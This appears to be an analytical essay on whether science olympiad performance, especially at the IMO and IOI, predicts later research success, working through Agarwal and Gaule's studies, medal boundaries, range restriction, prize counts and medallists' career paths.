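# Olympiad performance and early talent identification as predictors of research success

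## What do olympiads test, and what would it mean for them to predict research?

Science olympiads are yearly international contests in single subjects for secondary-school students, who qualify through national selection. The oldest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), dates from 1959. Physics followed in 1967, chemistry in 1968, informatics in 1989 and biology in 1990. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest in algorithmic programming. Some universities weigh olympiad results when they admit students. Some groups in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, look for future researchers among the contestants. People who recruit this way expect a strong result at 17 to be evidence about research at 30 or 40. How strong that evidence is depends on what the contests measure and on what "predict" means, since the word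 covers several different claims.

### The two contests

A country may enter up to six students in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they sit two exams on consecutive days. Each exam has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, an average of ninety minutes per problem. Contestants work alone, without books, calculators or computers. The participating countries propose the problems, which must be new to competitions and stay within pre-university mathematics, and a jury of team leaders chooses six. In practice, the problems cover algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting). Contestants write out full arguments, and markers score each solution from 0 to 7 in whole points, so a perfect score is 42.

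The IOI takes teams of up to four and has two competition days, each with a five-hour session and three tasks. The answers are computer programs. Under the olympiad's *IOI 2026 Contest Rules* (2026), contestants write in C++, and each task carries 100 points split among subtasks. A grading system runs every submission on a set of test cases, with limits on time and memory. A subtask normally earns the score of its worst test case, so a program that fails one test case can lose all the points for that subtask. Contestants see their scores during the contest and may try again, up to 50 times per task. No marker reads the reasoning behind the code. In *Empirical Study of Coding Behavior Under Time Constraints in the International Olympiad in Informatics*, Azizova, Muradov and Hasanov (2026) describe contestants' coding as pragmatic, aimed at efficiency more than at software engineering conventions,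 and point out that the scoreboard reveals little about how anyone reached a solution.

In both contests, someone else has chosen the question and knows that it can be answered in a few hours. A researcher usually doesn't know in advance whether a question has an answer or whether that answer is within reach.

### Who gets there, and who gets a medal

Most students are eliminated during national selection. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) describe the American process in *Finding Young Einsteins*. The top percentiles in an open contest advance to a harder one, the best 500 there qualify for the national olympiad, and further tests and training camps reduce the group to a team of six. The number of entrants varies enormously between countries. Brazil's olympiad for public schools draws about 18 million students, while in some countries only small groups of enthusiasts take part.

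Ability only partly determines which students advance through an olympiad. Tschisgale et al. (2024), in *Are Science Competitions Meeting Their Intentions?*, follow the German Physics Olympiad, where about 900 students submit first-round homework problems after working on them over about five months. Between 50% and 70% of them are invited to the second round, but only about half of those invited submit anything, because the problems are hard and take time. About 50 students then go to a week-long camp, 15 to the final round and five to the international contest.

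The cap on team size also distorts the records. A country with ten thousand serious competitors gets the same number of places as a country with a hundred, so the seventh-best young mathematician in a very strong country never appears, whatever he or she might have scored. Weaker students can also get places in countries with less competition. *Trends on Returning Contestants and Geography at the International Olympiad in Informatics* (Lee, Reizin and colleagues, 2024) found that students who attend three or more IOIs tend to start with weaker results than the typical contestant, and suggests this is probably because qualifying is easier where older students are weaker competitors.

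About half of IMO contestants win a medal. Medals may not go to more than half unless two-thirds of the jury agrees, and gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The 2026 contest in Shanghai had 666 contestants from 117 countries, both records according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) explains that, because many students tied, the jury could award either 313 or 349 medals. It chose 349 (55 gold, 105 silver, 189 bronze), so 36 students received bronze because of a vote. The minimum scores for gold, silver and bronze were 29, 23 and 16 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). An IMO medallist that year could therefore have scored anywhere from 16 points to the maximum of 42.

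The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets its medal boundaries by a fixed rule. Under its *Regulations* (2024), each boundary is the highest score that gives gold to at least a twelfth of contestants, gold or silver to at least a quarter, and some medal to at least half. In 2024 this produced 34 golds, 62 silvers and 93 bronzes among 362 contestants, according to the IOI's *Statistics*.

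### What goes into a medal

Olympiads plainly test skill at solving hard problems under time pressure. It's less clear how much of that skill is general intelligence. Tschisgale et al. review earlier work and find it inconsistent. One study of German physics finalists found only average general cognitive ability, while another found that successful competitors in science contests had excellent grades across their school subjects. Studies more consistently find that successful competitors know far more of their subject than schools teach. They also tend to describe themselves as hard-working and to come from families that took an interest.

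Knowledge of that kind comes from training, and the effect of training has been tested experimentally. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports an experiment with 620 students in 44 countries, all nominated by their national olympiad organisations. Half of them, chosen at random, got an 18-week live online course in combinatorics from Art of Problem Solving, the American company that has taught most recent members of the US team. The rest got the same material as an e-book with a study plan. On an exam about 20 weeks after the start, the students who were given the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher. Among the 39 students who later competed at the IMO, those given the course did better on the combinatorics problems and no differently on the others. The group is small, but this is the pattern one would expect if some of the points come from teaching.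 About 40% of all participants did not sit the final exam, so the 0.16 estimate is less reliable than a randomised design might suggest.

In the same experiment, roughly half of the students offered the free course barely took part, and 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. Agarwal and Gaule estimate a gain of about 0.66 standard deviations for those 15%, assuming that the offer of a place helped only those who used it. What they knew about the students beforehand, including test scores and background, explained about 10% of the variation in who kept going. Motivation to persist was therefore hard to predict, even among students who were already some of the best young mathematicians in their countries.

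Olympiad performance also depends on access to training. One participant, a 16-year-old on the Philippine island of Mindanao, would have needed two to three days on a ferry to attend national olympiad training in Manila. The online course did not remove such inequalities, as the gains were larger in capital cities and in countries with a strong olympiad tradition.

Olympiad scores also depend partly on luck on the day. Lee and colleagues looked at 1,038 students who competed at more than one IOI between 2011 and 2023. The correlation between one year's score and the next was high, at 0.77 to 0.79, so the first score accounts for about 60% of the variation in the second. Some of the rest comes from students improving at different rates. But around 35% of returning silver medallists rose to gold while around 20% fell to bronze, and students who had improved sharply one year tended to improve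 less the next, which is the usual sign of chance in a measurement. We shouldn't expect an olympiad score to predict a research career better than it predicts another olympiad score a year later, on the same kind of task.

### Four numbers that people confuse

Suppose that a country has 1,000,000 teenagers. Of these, 1,000 win olympiad medals, 100 later become leading researchers, and 10 do both. These figures are invented.

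| | Leading researchers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medallists | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Other teenagers | 90 | 998,910 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of people picked by the signal who go on to succeed, here 10 of 1,000 medallists, or 1%. *Coverage* is the share of eventual successes who were picked by the signal, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of the comparison group who succeed, here 100 in a million teenagers, or 0.01%. *Lift* is the hit rate divided by the base rate, here 100.

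In this example, medallists are 100 times likelier than the average teenager to become leading researchers, yet 99% of medallists do not become one, and 90% of leading researchers never won a medal. An admirer of olympiads can cite the first figure and a sceptic the other two, and both will be correct. Real careers seem to follow the same general pattern, since researchers who have tracked medallists find them much likelier than average to succeed, while most leading adults turn out not to have been early stars.

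Coverage also equals lift multiplied by the share of the population that the signal picks. In the example, medallists are 0.1% of the teenagers and the lift is 100, so coverage is 10%. The lift would have to be 500 for a thousand medals to cover half of the future leaders. Low coverage is close to inevitable for a prize that few people can win, so it is weak evidence against the prize as a signal, but it is a good reason not to select people by the prize alone.

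Lift depends just as heavily on the comparison group. Suppose 20,000 of the million go to the country's best universities, and 40 of the 100 leaders come from that group. The base rate in the group is 0.2%, so the lift of a medal measured against it is 5 instead of 100, even though the medallists are the same. For a recruiter who could otherwise advertise at those universities, 5 is the relevant figure.

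### What counts as success

The example assumed that everyone agrees on who the hundred leaders are. Studies have to measure research success by something countable, usually doctorates, papers, citations or prizes.

A doctorate is the easiest measure of research success to check and the least demanding. It shows that someone trained as a researcher, but not whether the research was any good. It also misses people who do important technical work without earning one, such as Guido van Rossum, who won an IMO bronze and created the programming language Python, and Vitalik Buterin, who won an IOI bronze and created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

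Paper counts measure output and favour people who publish in small pieces. Grigori Perelman, an IMO gold medallist, proved the century-old Poincaré conjecture in three online preprints that he never submitted to a journal, so a count of journal articles would leave out that work. Citations are a closer measure of influence, but they build up slowly and run much higher in big fields than in small ones, so comparing a number theorist with a biologist means little without adjusting for field. Both measures miss work that a company doesn't publish.

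Prizes are the closest measure of what people mean by great research, but they are rare, they come late in a career, and someone has to decide which ones matter. Agarwal and colleagues chose 126 awards by how often people view the awards' Wikipedia pages, and found 2,125 winners between 2010 and 2023. This is a reasonable way to avoid hand-picking, though it favours famous awards. Because prizes are rare, a handful of winners can change a result. Newer olympiads are also at a disadvantage, since the first IOI contestants are only in their fifties. The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, is open only to mathematicians up to the age of 40. Agarwal and colleagues observe that this may favour those who show early promise, much as a school competition does. Some of the agreement between the IMO and the Fields Medal could therefore come from both favouring early achievement.

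### Comparing the best with the best

Even with a good measure of success, a study of only exceptional people can understate how well a test predicts that success. Comparing only people within a narrow band of ability weakens the correlation, an effect called *range restriction*. Mathematical ability varies so much among teenagers as a whole that it outweighs most other influences on who could do research. It varies much less among IMO contestants, so taste in problems, persistence, a good supervisor and luck account for more of the differences between their careers.

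There is a standard formula for the size of the effect. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population and *u* is the spread of ability in the narrow group as a fraction of the spread in the population, the correlation within the group is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

provided that the relation is a straight line with equal scatter along it. Take a strong correlation of 0.6 and a group with a quarter of the normal spread. The formula gives 0.18. A study confined to medallists could report that figure, and a careless reader would conclude that ability hardly matters.

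The corrected figure of 0.6 applies to someone choosing from the whole population, but 0.18 is the right figure for choosing between two medallists, because both are already in the narrow group.

### Picking people and changing them

Everything so far concerns prediction, which can help decide whom to pick. Even an excellent predictor can leave open whether picking those people makes any difference. Tschisgale et al. note that the same personal traits can cause success in both the contest and the career. In that case, the medal would only be a sign of those traits, and awarding more medals would not produce more scientists. But olympiads might also contribute to later success. In China, India and Brazil, an outstanding result in the national mathematics contest can lead to direct admission to a prestigious university, and years of olympiad training may build useful skills. Agarwal and colleagues,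 whose own figures are about prediction, leave open whether excelling in a school contest has any causal effect on later achievement. The randomised course shows that training can raise exam scores, but not that it improves the quality of later research.

A *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, can isolate the effect of the medal itself. Three of the six British contestants at the 2026 IMO scored 22, one point short of silver. Students who score 22 and 23 are nearly identical in ability, so if, over many years of contests, those just above the cutoff had better careers, the silver medal would be the likely reason. The comparison would not measure the effect of training, because students on both sides of the cutoff have had it.

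The quantity that matters to anyone running a programme is its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what its participants achieve and what they would have achieved without it. Suppose a fellowship takes all 1,000 medallists from the example, and ten become leading researchers. If those ten would have done so anyway, the fellowship has a hit rate of 1% and a lift of 100, but no effect. A second fellowship takes 1,000 students without medals, and four become leading researchers, when only one would have done so without it. Its hit rate is 0.4%, but it has added three leading researchers.

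## Do better olympiad scores go with better mathematical research?

On average they do, although the scores leave most of the differences between careers unexplained. The main evidence comes from *Invisible Geniuses*, by the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2020), who looked up the later mathematical work of all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. Because they started with contestants rather than successful mathematicians, their data include people who left mathematics straight after school.

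Agarwal and Gaule matched the contestants' names to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer-run register of more than 200,000 doctorates, and to MathSciNet, an American Mathematical Society database that counts each author's papers and citations. They also recorded who won a Fields Medal and who gave an invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour among mathematicians. The counts of papers and citations stop in 2015, when contestants from 2000 were in their early thirties, so the data mostly miss people who did their best work later.

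Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean the ability to solve problems as a teenager, whether it came from nature, practice or both. They used the score from the last appearance of anyone who competed more than once. They did not adjust scores for age, which matters in a few cases. For example, Akshay Venkatesh won a bronze medal at 12 and a Fields Medal in 2018, but his bronze counts the same as an 18-year-old's with an equal score.

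### What ten extra points go with

The analysis is a linear regression:

*achievement* = *β* × *IMO score* + *country* + *year* + *error*

The country and year terms allow average achievement to differ by country and by year. The coefficient *β* is the difference in later achievement associated with one more point, after these adjustments. Adjusting for country matters because contestants from low-income countries later published about a third fewer papers than equally high scorers from rich countries.

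The full results are in the *Online Appendix* to Agarwal and Gaule (2020). The last column below scales them up to a ten-point gap, slightly less than one standard deviation of the scores.

| Later achievement | Average for all contestants | One more point | Ten more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | +1.0 percentage points | +10 percentage points |
| The same, from a top-ten university | 7% | +0.5 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
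| Mathematics papers | 3.3 | +2.6% | +30% |
| Citations to them | 35 | +4.3% | +54% |
| Invited speaker at the congress | 0.9% | +0.12 percentage points | +1.2 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points | +0.3 percentage points |

A contestant who scores 16 points, the average, has about a 22% chance of taking a PhD in mathematics. A contestant from the same country who scores 26 has about a 32% chance, and is nearly twice as likely to take it at one of the ten best universities.

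The percentages for papers and citations need more care to interpret. Output is extremely uneven. The average contestant has 35 citations, while one person has 11,062, about 7% of the total for the whole group. Agarwal and Gaule therefore used logarithms. Many contestants never published any mathematics, and zero has no logarithm, so they first added one to every count. The 30% is therefore a rise in "papers plus one". Averaged on this logarithmic scale, contestants have about half a paper each, and ten more points raise that to about one. The 30% figure therefore understates the difference for people who publish little.

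A straight line fits the two rarest achievements badly. It would give contestants with very low scores a negative chance of a Fields Medal. The actual chance is close to zero over most of the score range and rises near the top, so the "per point" figures in the last two rows are only averages.

Higher scorers published more partly because more of them became mathematicians. *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, also compared contestants who had all taken maths PhDs and found that the higher scorers were still more productive. Scores are therefore associated with how good a mathematician someone becomes, as well as with whether they become one.

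### Why the hardest problems predict more

Problems 3 and 6, the last on each day, are usually the hardest. Agarwal and Gaule could separate points on these two problems from points on the other four for 4,491 contestants. Each additional point on a hard problem is associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of earning a maths PhD, compared with 0.9 for a point on an easier problem. It is also associated with 3.8% more papers and 6.2% more citations, compared with 2.1% and 3.5% for an easier problem (the printed table seems to have the papers and citations columns swapped). For the chance of winning a Fields Medal, the increases are 0.07 and 0.02 percentage points.

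The difference for PhDs is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The differences for papers and citations are less likely to be due to chance, since they are about two and a half standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent.

A ceiling on the easier problems probably explains much of this. Full marks on the four easier problems come to 28 points, and the gold boundary was 30 in 2000 and 29 in 2026, so the strongest contestants have usually collected most of the easier points and differ mainly on problems 3 and 6. Training may also help more on the easier problems, while the hard ones may more often need an idea that nobody has taught, which would make them more like research. Agarwal and Gaule did not test either explanation. Two applicants with 21 points may have earned them on different problems, and a complete solution to a problem 3 is a better sign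 than the same number of points from easier problems.

### How much the score leaves unexplained

Score, country and year together account for about 15% of the variation in who takes a maths PhD (adjusted R² = 0.146), and about the same share of the variation in papers and citations. They account for 2% of the variation in who becomes a congress speaker and 0.1% of the variation in who wins a Fields Medal.

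The score alone explains even less, about 8% of the variation in who took a PhD, since its slope and spread imply a correlation of roughly 0.28. The share of contestants who took a PhD in mathematics rises steeply with medals, from about 15% of those without a medal to about 27% of silver and bronze medallists and about 38% of gold medallists. Still, most gold medallists did not take a maths PhD.

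Some of this weakness comes from the method. When only ten people in 4,710 achieve something, even a useful predictor can rarely have a high R². Range restriction also applies, so the 8% figure would be a poor guide to how much mathematical ability matters among teenagers in general.

Career choice accounts for much of the rest. Agarwal and Gaule searched the web for the 2,272 medallists in the group and found about 24% working in university mathematics, 13% elsewhere in universities and 18% in industry. They found no profile for the remaining 46% or so. The regression counts a medallist who becomes a leading biologist as having produced no research, apart from any papers listed in MathSciNet.

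This is a serious limitation because many medallists do research in other fields. Of the 2,785 people who won IMO medals between 1986 and 2005, at least 61% earned a PhD in some subject. Only about 29% of the medallists in Agarwal and Gaule's data have a PhD in mathematics. In their draft, they reported PhDs in other subjects for only around 5% of medallists, so their web search probably missed many.

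Career choices also depend on what other people expect. In *Against the research vs olympiads mantra*, the olympiad coach Evan Chen (2016) writes that before about 2010, people around the American training camp divided its alumni into those who went on to mathematical research and those who dropped out into software, finance or applied mathematics. The unspoken message was that the clever ones did research. If the best scorers felt that pressure most, it accounts for some of the link between scores and PhDs. The pressure would not as easily explain why, among people with PhDs, higher scorers also publish more.

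### Medallists against other mathematicians

Besides comparing contestants with one another, Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists and 520 silver and bronze medallists, all with maths PhDs, with the roughly 89,000 people who took maths PhDs between 1990 and 2010. They also compared the medallists with the 9,049 people in that group who graduated from a top-ten university.

Medallists did better on every measure, and gold medallists did best. Their lead in papers and citations was modest compared with their lead in congress invitations and Fields Medals. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter more for exceptional research than for routine work.

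They may be right, but the pattern would appear even if talent mattered equally at every level. Suppose research ability follows a bell curve in two groups, and one group's average is a standard deviation higher. If 16% of the weaker group reach a given level, 50% of the stronger group do, about three times the share. If only 0.13% of the weaker group reach a higher level, 2.3% of the stronger group do, about seventeen times the share. A moderate difference in averages therefore normally produces a large ratio for a rare prize.

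### Is "fifty times" right?

In the study, gold medallists were fifty times as likely as PhD graduates from top-ten universities to win a Fields Medal, but this figure is based on very few people.

Seven of the 145 gold medallists from the 1981–2000 contests, or 4.8%, have won the Fields Medal: Timothy Gowers, Grigori Perelman, Stanislav Smirnov, Terence Tao, Ngô Bảo Châu, Artur Avila and Maryam Mirzakhani. If the graduates' rate is a fiftieth of that, or just under 0.1%, about nine of the 9,049 graduates have won it. With counts of seven and nine, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 18 to about 130. The draft by Agarwal and Gaulé put the ratio at two orders of magnitude, or about a hundred, instead of fifty.

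Even 18 times would be a very large difference. But the figure covers only the 145 gold medallists who went on to a maths PhD, not all gold medallists, as the claim's wording suggests. Someone recruiting 17-year-olds can't know who will do a PhD. Seven of the roughly 380 gold medallists in the group is 1.8%, which lowers the ratio to about 19. That is still remarkable, since the comparison group had already finished doctorates at one of the world's best universities.

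Agarwal and Gaule also describe the comparison group inconsistently, in one place as mathematicians who never went to the IMO and in another as all PhD graduates, whether or not they had competed. If the group includes IMO medallists, the true gap is larger, because some of the Fields medallists from the top-ten universities had been to the IMO. They include Tao, who took his PhD at Princeton, and Mirzakhani, who took hers at Harvard.

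The Fields Medal's age limit favours early starters, which biases the comparison in the other direction, and medallists might have a smaller lead in a prize without one. Congress invitations have no age limit, and medallists lead by a wide margin there too, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. But the contestants were only in their thirties to mid-fifties when the study appeared, so the invitation count also favours early starters.

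Another comparison gives a similar result. A later study by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang found that olympiad medallists account for 13% of the winners of major mathematics prizes between 2010 and 2023. Their share of Fields Medals is several times that. Part of the gap exists because lifetime awards often go to people who were at school before their countries took part in the IMO, which the United States first entered in 1974 and China in 1985. The Fields Medal's age limit probably explains some of the rest.

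### Does the medal itself help?

A medal could help a student into a research career regardless of ability, by giving them confidence or getting their application noticed at a good university. Agarwal and Gaule tested this with a regression discontinuity at the medal boundaries. In 2000, for instance, 30 points earned gold and 29 earned silver. Contestants don't know the boundaries during the contest, so they can't aim to score just above one.

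Agarwal and Gaule converted each score into a distance from the medal boundary, separately for bronze, silver and gold, and pooled the three sets to get more data. They then fitted one straight line to the people below the boundary and another to the people above it. They estimated the medal's effect as the jump between the two lines at the boundary.

The pooled results show almost no jump at the boundaries. Crossing one raised the chance of a maths PhD by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, among people whose average chance was about 28%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 6.3. The estimated effects on papers and citations are both about 1%, with standard errors of 7% and 10%.

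The results for individual medals are less useful. Only 352 cases are close enough to the gold boundary to count, and the interval for the effect on earning a PhD runs from a fall of 30 percentage points to a rise of 32. Taken literally, the estimate at the bronze boundary would mean that winning the medal discourages people from earning a PhD, lowering their chance by 11 percentage points (standard error 5).

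The drop is more likely to be a fluke. Agarwal and Gaule estimated twelve effects across the three analyses, and about one in twenty estimates will look significant even when there is no real effect. The fitted line just below the bronze boundary is also suspiciously steep, rising by 4 percentage points for each IMO point, four times the usual rate. Extending that line to the boundary gives a prediction that the people just above it were unlikely to match. Papers, citations and PhDs from top-ten universities show no clear drop at the boundary.

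The test therefore rules out a large effect of a single medal on the chance of a PhD, but small effects could still add up for someone who crosses all three medal boundaries. If each boundary added the upper limit of 6.3 percentage points, the total would be about 19 points, most of the difference in PhD rates between gold medallists and contestants without a medal. At the best estimate of 1.4 points each, the total would be only about 4.

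The draft by Agarwal and Gaulé went further and concluded that the link between medals and achievement reflects talent, and that early success does not itself lead to later success. Comparing students just above and just below a medal boundary can't establish this, because both groups share any effect of training. They also share any benefit from reaching the IMO, such as contact with mathematicians and other ambitious students, and any confidence from their scores, since 29 and 30 feel much alike. A student who misses gold by a point can also still put a silver medal on a university application.

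### Fields medallists up to 2026

Agarwal and Gaulé counted 12 former IMO contestants among the 22 Fields medallists from 1994 to 2014. Two of the four winners in 2018, Venkatesh and Peter Scholze, had also competed at the IMO. Scholze had won three golds and a silver for Germany. None of the four winners in 2022 had competed.

In July 2026, two of the four winners were again IMO medallists, as the IMO (2026) announced. Yu Deng won gold in 2006, and Jacob Tsimerman won gold in 2003 and 2004, the second time with a perfect score. The other two winners were Hong Wang and John Pardon. Pardon had won three gold medals at the informatics olympiad.

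That makes 16 of 34 since 1994. The share fell from 12 of 22 in the earlier years to 4 of 12 in the later ones, but a drop at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five if nothing had changed. Nearly half is a very high share for a contest that only a few hundred new teenagers enter each year. Still, anyone who recruited only from the IMO would have missed the other 18.

Contestants did not need IMO gold to win the Fields Medal, either. Ten contestants from 1981–2000 have won it, and that count is final because the group is now too old for the prize. Seven of them had gold at their last IMO, Laurent Lafforgue had silver, and Elon Lindenstrauss and Venkatesh had bronze.

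### Do medallists still go into research?

The main study covers people who left school by about 2000, when strong young mathematicians had fewer well-paid alternatives to research. A blog post by xquant, *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up*, reports that 75% to 95% of gold medallists from the late 1990s went on to a PhD, depending on the year. By the early 2010s the range was 60% to 80%, a fall of about one percentage point a year.

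This is a hobbyist's count from web searches, joined to an older dataset that overlaps with it imperfectly. With some 40 or 50 gold medallists a year, chance can easily move one year's figure by ten points. A drop of 15 points across several years is harder to attribute to chance, but it may partly reflect the shorter time recent medallists have had to finish a PhD. In Agarwal and Gaule's data, the slowest tenth of those who earned maths PhDs took more than 13 years from their last IMO, and 2012 medallists reached the 13-year mark only in 2025. The blogger writes of people attending PhD programmes, so the count may include some who were still enrolled, which would reduce this problem.

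Some medallists are also missing from the data. A PhD nearly always leaves a trace online, but a job at a secretive investment firm may not. xquant observes that medallists who join the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies more or less vanish from the web. The true share with PhDs is therefore probably lower than the counted share in both periods, and the data don't show whether the fall is larger or smaller than it looks.

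The blogger thinks better jobs in technology and finance are the most likely cause. Another possible explanation was that medallists once needed a PhD to get to the United States and now go there as undergraduates. The data did not support this, because medallists who studied in the United States as undergraduates took PhDs as often as the rest. Finance firms do recruit early. A former contestant commented under the post that they had been to three olympiads and owned eight T-shirts from the trading firm Jane Street.

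There is little better evidence on the trend. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang report that more than half of the 500 best performers across the olympiads earned PhDs, but this figure doesn't show whether the share has risen or fallen. In a larger and more recent count, the venture capitalist Deedy Das used AI agents to search for about 18,000 medallists in mathematics, informatics and physics over 25 years, and traced roughly half. In a later part of *Where have the international math olympiad gold medalists ended up*, the blogger xquant considers this count better than their own in almost every way. According to a summary on the Chinese portal Sina, Das's count found 38 medallists at OpenAI, the fifth-largest employer of medallists on the list, and 15 at Anthropic.

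These figures are second-hand, and the real numbers are probably higher because half the medallists were not traced. They also show that repeating the original study on recent contestants would undercount research. Much of the research at such companies would not appear in MathSciNet, and a medallist who took a research job there without a doctorate would be counted as having left research.

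## Do informatics and other science olympiads predict as well as mathematics?

Informatics and the other science olympiads probably don't predict research success as well as mathematics does. IMO medals are more strongly associated with later research prizes than medals from any other olympiad. Informatics comes second, and physics, chemistry and biology are far behind. Only the lead of mathematics is secure, because the order of the other four depends on about twenty awards.

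The ranking comes from *Finding Young Einsteins*, which exists in two versions. For the November 2024 draft, Agarwal and colleagues built a database of 37,244 people from 141 countries who competed in the five oldest olympiads between 1959 and 2022. They then looked for these people among the winners of 126 science prizes from 2010 onwards. Olympiad contestants won 107 of the 2,124 awards (5%), and IMO contestants won 82% of those 107.

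Agarwal and colleagues also compared medallists with undergraduates from ten leading universities, about 1 in 4,150 of whom won a prize. The third column below shows gold medallists' additional chance of winning a prize, as a multiple of that rate. Zero would mean that gold medallists did no better than the university group, and −1 would mean that no gold medallist won a prize.

| Olympiad | Awards won by contestants | Extra chance of a prize with gold | Doctorates among the top 100 scorers of 2000 |
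|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 88 | 70 | 65% |
| Informatics | 10 | 17 | 46% |
| Physics | 9 | 3 | 66% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 4 | 66% |
| Biology | 0 | −1 | 48% |

About 1 in 56 IMO gold medallists won a prize. The extra chance of a prize falls from 70 for IMO gold to 24 for silver and 9 for bronze. In informatics it is 17 for gold, 4 for silver and 6 for bronze, and the difference between silver and bronze is well within the margin of error. The gold figures for physics and chemistry are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

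### Mathematicians have more prizes to win

Part of the lead of mathematics comes from the choice of prizes. IMO contestants won 12.6% of the mathematics awards, plus 11 awards in other fields. Those numbers imply about 600 mathematics awards, more than a quarter of the list, and mathematicians are a much smaller share of scientists than that. For computer science and biology, Agarwal and colleagues counted only early- and mid-career awards, because the IOI and the biology olympiad are so young. (Their introduction also mentions the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, which doesn't fit that rule.)

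Computer science has few prestigious prizes for its size. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The "Missing Nobels"*, ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and compared the number of awards in each field with the number of academics at 150 leading American universities. Physics had about five awards a year per thousand academics, compared with 1.4 in computer science. Mathematics was among the seven fields with the most awards per academic. No prize on the list was specific to AI. Only three were for early- or mid-career researchers, and two of those, the Fields Medal and the ICTP Ramanujan Prize, go to mathematicians.

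The criteria for choosing these 99 prizes differ from those in the 2024 draft, but any list of famous prizes is likely to have a similar bias toward mathematics. An excellent young computer scientist has fewer prizes to win than an equally good young mathematician, so counting prizes probably understates how well the IOI predicts research success.

Physics contestants won only nine awards, even though their olympiad is just eight years younger than the IMO and hardly any field has more famous prizes for its size. One possible reason is that research outside mathematics depends more on luck and equipment, which no contest can predict. Agarwal and colleagues reject this explanation because IMO medallists often win prizes in other sciences. But the medallists won only 11 of roughly 1,500 awards, less than 1%, which is too few to rule the explanation out.

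They also suggest that mathematics problems may test abilities that matter across the sciences, or that the mathematics contest may attract more students because it requires little beyond pen and paper. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The second would make an IMO medal a better signal even if there were nothing special about the problems, because placing equally high means more when more students compete.

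### How few people the figures depend on

The 2,124 awards went to 1,744 people, because some won more than one. The regression results imply that just under 60 of the 1,744 winners, or about 3%, were olympiad medallists.

The numbers for a single olympiad are very small. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives about 550 IOI gold medallists, of whom perhaps two to four had won a prize, so one winner more or fewer would change the figure of 17 by a quarter or more. The overall gap between mathematics and informatics is more reliable. For medals of all colours combined, the extra chance is 30 for the IMO and 10 for the IOI, a bigger difference than random variation would usually produce.

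Some people also hold medals from more than one olympiad. The regression estimates what each medal adds after allowing for the others, so someone with gold in both mathematics and informatics contributes to both estimates. This is presumably why physics silver comes out at −1.6, a figure that a plain comparison could not produce because it would mean fewer than zero winners. When Agarwal and colleagues rank the medals by hit rate, IOI gold comes second, ahead of IMO silver, but the regression puts IMO silver ahead of IOI gold. The hit rate is more useful to a recruiter who sees only IOI results, but one who already knows the applicants' IMO results needs the regression.

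The biology and chemistry olympiads may still have some predictive value. The biology olympiad, for example, could be a moderately good signal and still have no prizewinners among its medallists, who number perhaps 3,500 by the same kind of calculation. If these medallists won prizes as often as the university group, we'd expect about one winner. If they won three times as often, we'd expect two or three, with about a one in twelve chance of seeing none.

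### Graduates of every subject

The 813,481 people in the university group studied every subject, and a history student has almost no chance of winning a physics prize. If a third of the group studied science and won all the prizes, science students would win at three times the group's average rate. An IOI gold medallist, who is eighteen times as likely to win a prize as the average graduate, would then be about six times as likely to win one as a science student. The one-third figure is invented, but the correction has to be large.

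Caltech is a good check because nearly all of its undergraduates study science or engineering. One in 862 of them won a prize, the highest rate among the ten universities. IMO gold medallists won prizes at about 15 times that rate, and IOI gold medallists at about four times. A fourfold increase is still useful, but it is much smaller than a 17-fold one, and it is based on the same two to four winners.

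The comparison also makes the olympiads look worse than it should, because medallists who went to one of the ten universities count on both sides, which narrows the gap. This overlap is growing. Nearly half of IMO gold medallists now take their first degree at MIT, up from none thirty years ago, according to xquant.

The other problem is that recent medallists have had less time to build a research career. The regression covers 21,243 medallists. The five olympiads together had about 350 contestants in 1985, 1,000 in 1996 and 1,800 in 2022. That implies roughly 17,000 places between 1980 and 2003, and many of those contestants won no medal. Agarwal and colleagues must therefore have included many later medallists, although a note to one of their charts gives 2003 as the last year. They collected the lists of winners in November 2022, when an IOI medallist from 2003 was about 37 and one from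 2020 was probably still a student. The youngest people in the university group, by contrast, had enrolled in 2009. Leaving out the most recent medallists would raise the olympiad figures, and would probably raise informatics more than mathematics, because a larger share of IOI medallists are recent.

### Do informatics medallists leave for industry?

Agarwal and colleagues searched online for the 100 top scorers at each olympiad in 2000 and found doctorates for 46% of the informatics group and 65% of the mathematics group. The gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Team size doesn't explain it either. Countries send four students to the informatics olympiad and six to the mathematics olympiad, which makes the informatics top 100 a less select group, but chemistry teams also have four students, and 66% of chemistry's top scorers earned doctorates.

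Industry jobs are the most obvious explanation. A strong programmer can get a well-paid technical job at 22, while someone who wants to work as a physicist usually needs a doctorate. Important work in industry may also win no scientific prize. Three of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, took part in olympiads, though Agarwal and colleagues don't say in which subjects. They have no data on employers, and they say they will discuss why doctorates are less common among participants in some olympiads but never do.

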